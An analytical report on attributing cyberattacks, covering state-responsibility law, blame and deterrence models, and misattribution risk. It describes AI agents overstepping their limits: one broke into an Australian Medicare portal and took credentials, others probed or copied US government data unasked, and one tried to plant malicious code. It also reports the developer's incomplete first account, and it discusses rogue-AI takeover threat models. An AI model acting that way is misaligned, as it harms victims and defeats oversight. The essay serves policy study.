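Officials who have a convincing finding must still decide whom to tell and when. American officials anonymously blamed Russia for Olympic Destroyer in February 2018, and Britain did not publicly blame Russia until October 2020.

### From a finding to a statement

Analysts normally give their final judgement a confidence level. A 2018 guide to cyber attribution from the office of the US Director of National Intelligence explains the three levels. High confidence means that the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt and no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing, and that only circumstantial evidence supports the alternatives. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way, but important information is missing.

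Intelligence agencies can reach the same conclusion with different levels of confidence. In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all judged that the Russian government had wanted to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment, while the National Security Agency had only moderate confidence. The judgment was about motive, which is usually harder to establish than the source of an intrusion.

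Governments often consult allies before making a public accusation. Allies may have evidence of their own, and a joint accusation is harder to dismiss as one country's quarrel. When Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, Australia, Canada, Denmark and New Zealand quickly supported the accusation. Such support shows political agreement, but it adds little evidence if the allies relied on the same intelligence.

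The United States used almost every available measure in response to the hacking of the Democratic National Committee. On 4 August 2016 the CIA's director privately warned the head of the FSB, and in early September President Obama told Vladimir Putin in person to stop. The administration publicly accused the Russian government on 7 October, then imposed sanctions and expelled 35 Russian officials on 29 December. In July 2018 prosecutors indicted twelve Russian military intelligence officers. The government was therefore confident enough to confront Moscow nine weeks before it told the public. The indictment needed the most detailed evidence because it named individuals and prosecutors had to be ready to prove the charges in court, even though the officers were unlikely to appear there.

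With NotPetya the gap was at least as long. According to classified reports that the Washington Post described in January 2018, the CIA had concluded with high confidence in November 2017 that Russian military intelligence was responsible. The public accusation came in February, at least eleven weeks later, so judging the investigation by the date of the announcement would make it seem much harder than it was.

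Governments do not always publicly accuse the state they suspect. In 2015 the US government discovered that intruders had stolen tens of millions of sensitive personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management. The Director of National Intelligence called China the leading suspect, but Davis and colleagues noted two years later that the government had made no public accusation, although many people held China responsible. One plausible reason is that the theft was espionage, which the United States also practises. The norms that the major cyber powers endorsed in 2015 do not prohibit espionage.

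### When conduct counts as a state's own

A government that accuses another of breaking international law has to show that the conduct counts as the other state's own and that it broke an obligation. The rules for attributing conduct to a state are in articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of these rules as existing law, although the articles are not a treaty.

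| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's own | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries, armies and intelligence services | An army unit breaks into a foreign company |
| 5 | Other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they use that power | A private firm runs cyber operations under a statutory mandate |
| 8 | People who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | Criminals attack a ministry on an intelligence officer's orders |
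| 11 | Anyone, if the state acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own | A government takes over an attack that activists began |

Control under article 8 is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because the United States had not had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. A security company's phrase "state-sponsored" can therefore cover legally different cases. If GTG-1002, the group behind the Claude Code espionage campaign, is a unit of China's Ministry of State Security, article 4 applies. If it is a contractor, money and general encouragement from the ministry would not be enough to make China responsible.

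An AI agent directed by people is legally much like any other tool, and the articles apply to the people who direct it. Under article 7, a state remains responsible for organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The same reasoning probably applies when an intelligence service's AI agent breaks into more systems than its operators intended. The state's responsibility is less clear when the AI agent belongs to a hired hacker, because article 7 does not extend to people covered only by article 8.

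A state is not responsible merely because a private developer based there loses control of a test. It may be responsible if its government runs the test. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British state, and in July 2026 an agent in one of its tests tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Under Articles 4 and 7, the attempt arguably counts as British conduct. Britain would have broken international law only if the attempt also violated an obligation to another state, which seems unlikely because the project was run by volunteers and rejected the code.

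Articles 4, 5 and 8 do not fit a misaligned AI without a sponsor. Article 11 could apply if a government found such an AI attacking a rival from servers on its territory, then protected the AI and continued the attack as its own. Merely welcoming the attack would not be enough. The International Court of Justice used the same reasoning in 1980 about the militants who had seized the American embassy in Tehran, because Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and kept it going.

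In 2015, a UN group of government experts added a voluntary norm that asks states to consider all relevant information about an incident, including the wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. The group also said that states should substantiate their accusations, and a successor group repeated this in 2021. Neither group specified how much evidence is enough, and Britain maintains that states have no legal duty to publish any. From 2026 onward, states should also consider the possibility that no person or government intended the attack.

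### Duties of the state where an agent runs

A state may also have a duty to the victim of an attack it did not carry out. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which concerned mines off the Albanian coast, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about whether this binds them in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands accept a legal duty, while Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by international lawyers, supports such a duty, but Davis and colleagues point out that the manual is not binding.

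A state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop cyberattacks from its territory is easier to apply to an AI with no sponsor than the rules on a state's own conduct are, because the victim does not need to find anyone who gave an order. The victim has to trace the attack to servers in a particular country, notify the government there, and show that the government could reasonably have stopped the attack and didn't. An AI that moves between countries every few days could make this slow, and a state with few technical experts is only required to do what it can.

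The duty also depends on whether a government knows of a particular attack from its territory or only knows that AI tests sometimes go out of control. The *Tallinn Manual* reports that most of its experts rejected a general duty to prevent attacks that have not yet begun, so the duty gives little support to a claim that a state should have supervised its AI companies more closely.

If the local government cannot help, a victim state might invoke necessity. Necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act, such as disabling a server abroad, when nothing else would protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The victim does not have to identify a responsible state, but the conditions are strict, and a cyberattack on a health statistics portal would not come close to meeting them.

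### Schnader's unattributable entity

In *Mal-Who?*, the American lawyer Schnader (2019) considered cyberattacks without a sponsor long before AI agents could carry them out. He described a "cyberspace-bound, decentralized autonomous entity" (CyDAE) that would have no body or single location and would act without direction from its creators. He conceded that machine learning was far from producing one and that the threat seemed far-fetched.

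Schnader distinguished technical attribution, which identifies or locates the attacker, from legal attribution, which assigns responsibility for a wrongful act. Legal attribution needs at least some technical evidence connecting an actor with the attack. Human attackers can hide such evidence but never completely erase it, whereas an AI that acted entirely alone might have no current link to any person or state. Even if a government identified a CyDAE, it would have no settled way to decide whether the system is located where most of its servers are or where its data is, or whether it shares the nationality of its creators, if anyone can find them. He thought attribution was harder still because nobody can fully explain why such systems act as they do, and the law has no suitable form of legal personhood for them.

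The part about missing links is largely right. If no state directed an AI or adopted its conduct, the correct legal answer under the articles is that its attacks can't be attributed to a state.

The other parts are weaker. Investigators do not need to understand a model's reasoning to establish whose server it ran on or who paid for it. Explanations matter more for judging intent, and the transcripts of 2026 sometimes provided better evidence of intent than investigators get from a human suspect. People are also still responsible for what an AI does even though it is not a legal person, just as the law holds whoever fires a missile responsible. Making an AI a legal person could even help its owners by giving them an entity to blame.

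Running an AI system on servers in many countries creates a practical problem more than a legal gap, because each server is in a country whose authorities can seize it under local law. If a system ran on machines in 30 countries, the authorities would have to cooperate and act quickly, but they would not need to decide the system's nationality first.

Schnader proposed a registry of AI systems, a standard of explainability, human control over any legal entity created for an AI, and universal jurisdiction over malicious CyDAEs that conceal their links to people or states. A registry might have helped Hugging Face find OpenAI if it had listed systems under test and some recognisable trace of each. It would not help with a copy that had escaped or that criminals had stolen. Universal jurisdiction would let any country's courts hear a case, but they could not imprison a CyDAE. Nor would such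 jurisdiction entitle a country's police to seize machines abroad.

### The Medicare statistics portal

A breach by OpenAI's agents tested how a government reacts when the intruder is a machine and the responsible company is foreign. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

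| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
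| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, informs the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

Nothing in this record suggests that Australia had detected the intrusion itself. The agency's account begins with OpenAI's email, and its staff spent the next days checking whether the flaw existed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. The published accounts mention no earlier suspect, apparently because nobody in Australia knew there was an intruder.

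The attribution therefore came from an admission by OpenAI, whose model was responsible. Australia could test parts of it by confirming the flaw and comparing the portal's logs with OpenAI's description. It still depended on OpenAI for the agent's identity and purpose, and the company's first account was incomplete. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes a statement of 28 September saying that what the model retrieved included credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI has consistently said that the model did not access individual patient records.

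The email's form also delayed the response. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the email began by notifying the agency of a "security vulnerability" found during a review of model activity. A reader in a hurry could have taken it for a routine bug report and missed the admission that OpenAI's own model had used the bug. OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public report flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff initially rated the incident as low impact.

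The email came 84 days after the intrusion, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI apparently did not notice the incident in its records for about the first eight weeks, then knew about it for the remaining four without telling Australia. The company attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon also said at the hearing that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical counterparts, as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

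The Australian government then kept the matter private for another two weeks. Its officials worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. As with NotPetya, the date of the public statement reflected how ready officials were to go public as well as what they knew.

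Albanese held OpenAI responsible and complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman. None of the accounts mentions an accusation against the United States. This fits the law, since nothing suggests that the American government ordered the test or knew of the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the taskforce and forensic investigation Albanese announced. The taskforce was also to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. Australian law prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but such offences usually require that a person intended the access, and OpenAI says nobody did.

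On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models had accessed government sites without authorisation. Albanese responded more mildly than before, calling the company very constructive and open, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*. By the hearing, OpenAI had introduced real-time monitoring and a rule to notify victims before it fully understood an incident. KBC adds that OpenAI told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The company also supported mandatory reporting of such incidents. By late November, the government was planning dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

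OpenAI told the hearing that it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. Its review of earlier tests goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of material and costs more than $500,000 a day. A developer with less money or under less public pressure might not search so thoroughly, and some victims would then never find out.

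### Visits to American government websites

On 25 September, a day after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes two of the cases. Agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys that gave access to government data but retrieved only public information. The commission said nobody had accessed non-public information, and the department found no evidence that its website or databases had been affected.

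The research laboratory Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attack on the website of the department's civil rights office, which OpenAI had not confirmed. OpenAI said its agents had not used agency credentials or changed anything on the commission's sites. Transluce also found unwanted activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and of five states, but could not clearly link all of it to OpenAI.

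The United States was in an unusual position here as both the victim and the home of the developer. It had no foreign state to accuse and could investigate the company under its own laws. But part of Transluce's findings remains unexplained, which shows that activity can go unattributed even when the victim and the developer are in the same country. Other developers run tests too, so somebody still has to match the activity with a particular developer's records.

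### An attribution body without governments

Outsiders have good reason to want an independent investigator when the company under suspicion holds the evidence, or when an accusing government keeps its evidence secret. Davis and colleagues explored this idea in 2017, after finding that investigators of major attacks used no standard method or common scale of confidence, and that the public often doubted their conclusions. International organisations monitor compliance with nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but nothing similar exists for cyberattacks.

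Researchers funded by Microsoft proposed a permanent organisation of companies and other non-state experts that would investigate major attacks and publish its conclusions with the evidence, but leave punishment to others. Governments would have no formal representation because they often name attackers for political reasons and then withhold the evidence. Microsoft's president publicly called for a similar organisation in the same year as the study. Microsoft's involvement does not make the argument wrong, and the researchers presented their work as a preliminary exploration, without claiming to prove that their design was the best.

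Their most important concession is that some cases need intelligence that only governments have. The body would therefore be least able to identify careful state attackers, the ones governments most want credibly identified. In the Olympic Destroyer case, it could have published proof that someone had forged the header, as Kaspersky did, but it might not have named the forger for months or years.

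A new attribution body might also struggle to show that it is independent of governments. In 2017 the American government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's software because it feared Russian influence over the company. Russia or China could raise the same objection to a body staffed mainly by American security firms. Private organisations already attribute many attacks, so a new body would be worthwhile only if it offered better review and more open evidence.

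For attacks by AI agents, such a body could have combined the separate observations of RubyGems, the German wiki and Hugging Face sooner than volunteers did. But it would have lacked the records at OpenAI that settled these cases. It would therefore need developers to agree to search their logs when it sends them the details of an attack, and it would need a way to check their answers. Microsoft would be an awkward founder because it is a major investor in OpenAI and sells it computing power.

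Even with those agreements, nobody could have referred the Medicare intrusion to the body, because nobody in Australia knew about it. The reporting duty that Australia is considering would help more in such cases, as long as the developer looks for incidents and the law sets a deadline. Neither measure would provide records of an open-weight model run privately, or of an AI that has escaped from its developer.

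## Whether a wrong attribution could start a conflict between states

After the Medicare intrusion, Australia complained to a company and accused no foreign government. A wrong attribution would be more dangerous if an AI did serious damage during a confrontation between two states that already expected attacks from each other. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party sets off between two others.

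### From an intrusion to a war

A misattributed cyberattack could lead to war only if it did serious harm and the victim state had a plausible suspect, enough confidence to act, and the will to retaliate. The accused state would then have to respond with greater force, rather than deny the charge or leave the retaliation unanswered.

Few intrusions do enough harm to start a conflict between states. The best-documented AI-run intrusions of 2025 and 2026 exposed data or filled registries with junk, but killed nobody. It may be unclear when many small attacks add up to something worse. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which participants considered criminals exploiting a fictional AI model. In all three, they debated at what pace and scale such attacks become a national crisis.

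The victim of a harmful attack may not have a firm suspect. In the early 2000s, hackers stole helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and plans for a Mars orbiter from American networks in a campaign known as Titan Rain. According to Kellogg Insight, the United States did not retaliate because attribution was difficult. Investigators had traced the attacks to Chinese addresses, but other attackers had reason to work through Chinese computers because Americans would suspect China.

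Even governments that know who attacked them often don't accuse the attacker. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples from outside computing. Syria did not immediately blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility that Syria was building, and Japan did not directly accuse China of halting exports of rare earths to force the release of a fishing captain. Neither Syria nor Japan had a response that would have improved its position.

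Retaliation doesn't always provoke more retaliation. When the United States expelled 35 Russian officials in December 2016, Vladimir Putin initially expelled no Americans in return.

Some invented numbers show how these obstacles combine. Suppose that an AI has already done serious harm, and that each percentage in the table applies only if the previous step has happened:

| Step | In calm times | In a military crisis |
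|---|---|---|
| The victim suspects a rival state | 50% | 90% |
| It becomes confident enough to act | 30% | 50% |
| It retaliates with force | 5% | 30% |
| The accused state responds with more force | 30% | 60% |
| All four | 0.2% | 8% |

No single step is more than six times as likely in the crisis as in calm times, but the whole sequence is 36 times as likely. A long record of restraint in calm times is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a crisis.

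### Three teenagers and the suspicion of Iraq

The closest historical case is from 1998, when the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq over United Nations weapons inspections. The Defense Department discovered that intruders, apparently operating from Abu Dhabi, were taking sensitive data from military networks. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, the department's investigation, called Solar Sunrise, initially attributed the attacks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were in fact three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

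The timing probably did much to make Iraq a suspect. In a quieter month, officials might have suspected amateurs sooner. The wrong attribution affected what the US government did, but it fell well short of starting a war. The United States did not bomb Iraq over the intrusions, and investigators found the real culprits.

If an AI had carried out the same intrusions, investigators might still have cleared Iraq by tracing the connections beyond Abu Dhabi, but they would have found no teenagers whose confession could confirm that Iraq was not responsible.

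### The blame game

Edwards and colleagues built a formal model of when a victim should accuse someone. In this "blame game", player A decides whether to attack, and player B, the victim, then decides whether to blame A, which can include retaliating. The outcome depends on whether A is vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it.

If A is vulnerable, B gains g from blaming it. If A isn't, blame costs B an amount C, perhaps because B looks powerless or A hits back. Saying nothing costs B an amount n, for example in public anger at its passivity. If B thinks A is vulnerable with probability v, blame is better than silence when

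v × g − (1 − v) × C > −n

which is the same as

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

With g = 1, C = 2 and n = 0.2, B should blame A if v is above 60%. If public outcry raises n to 1.1, the threshold drops to 30%. Public outcry can therefore make a government willing to accuse a rival even if it has learned nothing new about the attack.

This rule applies when the victim does not know how vulnerable A is. A victim that knows should always blame a vulnerable A, and should blame an invulnerable one only if silence would harm the victim more than an empty accusation. Edwards and colleagues plausibly explain the restraint of Syria and Japan this way, but they infer these harms from what the governments did, so the cases illustrate the model without testing it.

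The probability v measures how much blame would hurt A, not whether A is guilty. In the basic game, A is the attacker. To study mistakes, Edwards and colleagues ask when a third party or an accident could break a peace between A and B. If someone else attacks B and B believes A did it, B decides whether to blame A by the same rule. If B does, A becomes the injured party and decides whether to attack B. Peace breaks down only if B finds blame worthwhile and A then finds an attack worthwhile, so a third party can't cause a war between two states if either has too much to lose.

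In this model, an AI that nobody suspects could be either the attacker or a third party. A misaligned AI attacking without a sponsor would be invulnerable, since blame would not hurt it. The model implies that an invulnerable attacker will always attack, even if attribution and defences improve. The victim can only limit its own losses, for instance by calming public anger at its silence. As a third party, the AI could leave a state to take the blame. B's formula would not protect an innocent state, and would even make it an attractive one to accuse if it were easy to punish.

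Edwards and colleagues also find that better attribution alone rarely helps a victim deter attacks, but that a large imbalance in two states' ability to attribute attacks is dangerous. A state that cannot identify its attackers expects to be a victim and may strike first because it has little to lose. Peace would be more stable if both sides could attribute attacks well.

### Why better attribution can weaken deterrence

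*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, models one defender and a fixed list of potential attackers, at most one of whom has an opportunity to attack at a time. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the targets, the servers and the style of the code. It uses this signal and each attacker's usual behaviour to calculate how likely each one is to be guilty.

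The defender gains y from punishing the guilty party and loses 1 − y from punishing an innocent one. It therefore expects to gain from punishing a suspect if the probability of guilt is greater than 1 − y.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, as Iran did when it blamed faulty parts and incompetent engineers for the damage Stuxnet had done. It can identify the wrong attacker, as in Solar Sunrise. Or it can see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired to test its defences.

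In the model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence. Detecting more attacks also strengthens it if the defender correctly identifies the newly detected attackers, but can weaken it if the new evidence points to the wrong party.

Baliga and his co-authors illustrate this with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran punishes a country only if it is more than 75% sure. Then it improves its detection of Israeli attacks:

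| Attack | Iran sees nothing | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | Never |
| Israeli, after the improvement | Never | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50%. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, so Iran punishes the apparent attacker in both cases.

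After the improvement, many of the attacks that look Saudi are Israeli. At the old rates of attack, Iran could be only 38% sure that such an attack was Saudi, so it stops punishing Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. As a result, the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to about 62%, so Iran stops punishing Israel too. In the end both countries attack whenever they can, even though Iran misses fewer attacks than before.

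Trying to identify attackers with more certainty can also backfire. In another example, the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and that appears in a quarter of its attacks. Finding the code proves that North Korea was responsible. But when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers and the code is missing, American officials now think a false alarm is more likely. They retaliate in such cases a third of the time, down from two thirds, and North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25% to 33%.

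The model also implies that giving the defender a more destructive weapon always improves deterrence, whereas adding a milder one may weaken it by tempting the defender to retaliate in doubtful cases. This conclusion needs caution because the model ends when the defender retaliates. In the model, an innocent state cannot strike back, so a mistake causes a fixed loss and cannot start a war. Outside the model, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that answering every cyberattack forcefully risks hitting the wrong party and could escalate catastrophically.

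### A suspect missing from the list

In this model, an attack by an AI that is not on the defender's list of suspects resembles a false alarm, because the defender has evidence of an attack but no one on the list attacked. If the defender doesn't know this can happen, it divides all its suspicion among the listed states and becomes too ready to punish them. If it does know, it trusts its evidence less and punishes less often, which makes attacking more attractive to those states. Adding AI to the list therefore protects innocent states but also makes it easier for guilty ones to escape punishment.

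A simple calculation shows how much an incomplete list can matter. Suppose that punishing the guilty party brings a benefit B, that punishing an innocent one does harm C, and that p is the probability that the suspect is guilty. Retaliation pays on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

p > C / (B + C)

If B = 1 and C = 2, the threshold is 2/3, or about 0.67. Suppose the true probabilities, given all the evidence, are 0.45 for state A, 0.15 for state B and 0.40 for an AI acting without any state. State A is the most likely culprit, but retaliating against it would be a mistake because 0.45 is below the threshold.

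Officials who don't consider that an AI might be responsible divide its 0.40 probability between the two states in proportion to their existing probabilities. This raises state A's probability to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is above the threshold. They therefore expect retaliation to bring an average gain of 0.25 (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2). Retaliation actually brings an average loss of 0.65, because there is a 55% chance that state A is innocent.

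They could have avoided this error without an accurate estimate. If they had given an AI even a 12% chance of being responsible and kept the ratio between the two states' probabilities the same, state A's probability would have been 66%, just below the threshold.

The effect depends on the kind of retaliation, because a mistaken diplomatic protest does less harm than a mistaken air strike. With B still equal to 1, the results are:

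| Harm of punishing an innocent state (C) | Probability needed | Decision if officials leave out the AI (0.75) | Decision if they include it (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | Retaliate | Retaliate |
| 2 | 0.67 | Retaliate | Hold back |
| 9 | 0.90 | Hold back | Hold back |

Leaving the AI off the list changes the decision only in the middle row. For the mildest measures, state A is suspicious enough to justify acting either way. For measures that could start a war, a cautious government would want a probability above 0.75, even if it used the list that omits the AI. The danger is greatest when officials underestimate how much harm a mistake would do, for example because they expect the accused state to back down.

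### Restraint in practice, games and surveys

Governments have rarely answered cyberattacks with military force. Israel apparently became the first to do so openly in May 2019, when it bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. It was already exchanging heavy fire with Hamas, so the cyberattack did not start the fighting.

Restraint has also limited the damage from early suspicions. In 2014 the FBI examined whether Russia was behind a large theft of data from the bank JPMorgan Chase. Prosecutors later charged a group of criminals who had used the data for stock fraud. If the American government had retaliated against Russia in the first weeks, it would probably have punished the wrong party.

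Games and experiments broadly support this record. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider studied US Naval War College strategic wargames from 2011 to 2016 and found that players were generally reluctant to answer cyberattacks with conventional force. In a survey experiment, she and Sarah Kreps found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects.

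Public support for retaliation seems to depend on whether a cyberattack kills people. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed roughly 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television reports of invented cyber and conventional terrorist attacks. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained this support better than fear did. The viewers don't decide whether a state retaliates, but their anger is the kind of pressure that lowers the threshold in the blame game.

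None of these studies involved an AI that players or respondents mistook for a state. They provide evidence about willingness to retaliate, but little about whether officials would pick the wrong target.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND tested something closer to this in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants across the four runs, 17 of them current or former American officials and the rest analysts, played the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis.

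In the first half, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

All four groups discussed who was behind the attack, and the responses they favoured depended on the answer:

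| Suspect | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

The players saw that the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking China for help against an AI. A wrong attribution could therefore do harm without causing a war, because it could prevent the cooperation needed to stop the real attacker.

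The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses.

The exercise is weak evidence of what a real government would do. Smith and colleagues summarise discussions and do not count how many players would have ordered an attack on China. The participants also knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they considered an AI a possible culprit from the start, while the officials in the worked example had no such hint. The exercise also gave players the right answer after a week. Attributing the Hugging Face break-in took ten days with the developer's help, and that was one of the fastest real attributions.

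### Faster and deadlier attacks

The evidence that states show restraint comes mostly from cases of espionage, theft and temporary disruption. In a University of Michigan news release by Moore, Robert Axelrod, who helped create the blame game, said that future cyberattacks could be much larger than any so far. A government that tolerated the theft of personnel files might not tolerate 26 deaths. The American nuclear strategy of 2018 allowed for the possible first use of nuclear weapons after a devastating non-nuclear attack, including a cyberattack.

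Slow attribution helps an attacker escape, but it also gives governments time to calm down and find mistakes. If AI agents attacked power stations every few hours, leaders might feel they couldn't wait for an investigation. Commanders may also act without consulting them. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* notes that by 2018 the United States had delegated many decisions about cyber retaliation to the head of its Cyber Command, with little need to consult other agencies. The delegation doesn't cover air strikes, but the target of a cyberattack may not see it as minor.

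A large AI-run attack would be less likely to start a war if it spread through networks everywhere, because it would probably also hit the state that others suspected. Few governments would attack their own power stations to avoid suspicion, so the damage would suggest that the state was not responsible. In the RAND exercise, the reports of similar attacks around the world were a clue of this kind. An AI that attacked only one side during a crisis, for reasons nobody could work out, would leave no such clue.

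A war caused purely by mistaking an AI's attack for a state's seems unlikely in ordinary times, since it requires a deadly attack, an obvious suspect and two governments willing to escalate. The risk is greater when two states are already close to war, but even then the AI would more likely add to a conflict that had other causes than start one by itself.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

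After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a direct channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which agree in substance, although the White House version uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". The governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November.

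The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who called such a hotline potentially "a step in the right direction". He said that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. The investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would staff each end of the line.

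EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. As of mid-November, public statements had not explained who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military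 SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Neither government appears to have announced by late November that the incident channel was working. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The channel could help most when a developer in one country loses control of an agent that attacks the other country. If a warning arrived before the victim had chosen a suspect, the victim would consider an AI as a possible attacker, and in the worked example even a 12% probability was enough to change the decision. But the warning has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, which could be too long in a military crisis.

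A bare denial would do very little to convince the victim, because guilty and innocent governments would both send one. A guilty government might also claim that its attack was an accident involving a runaway agent. A convincing message would have to include something the victim could check, such as the agent's logs or the names of the servers it had used. OpenAI and Hugging Face settled their case by comparing such details, but rival governments would be much more reluctant to show each other their records.

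The channel would also be of little help if neither government could identify the AI. If an open-weight model on private machines attacked American infrastructure, Beijing might have no more evidence than Washington. Beijing could still offer to help with the search or to shut down servers on its own territory. A guilty government would find that riskier than a denial, so the offer would be some evidence of innocence.

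## What anonymity would be worth to a misaligned AI

An unsolved case gives an attacker time, which helps only if the attacker uses it. The worry with a misaligned AI is that it would use the time to become too strong to stop. Writers on AI takeover, in which an AI seizes control from people, have described versions of this since at least 2014. They mostly expect the AI to hide at first, but they differ on what it would hide, from whom and for how long. Words such as "hide" and "plan" describe behaviour here. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI beyond human control, notes that such words are a convenient vocabulary, not a claim about what goes on inside a machine.

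### Takeover stories from Bostrom to Clymer

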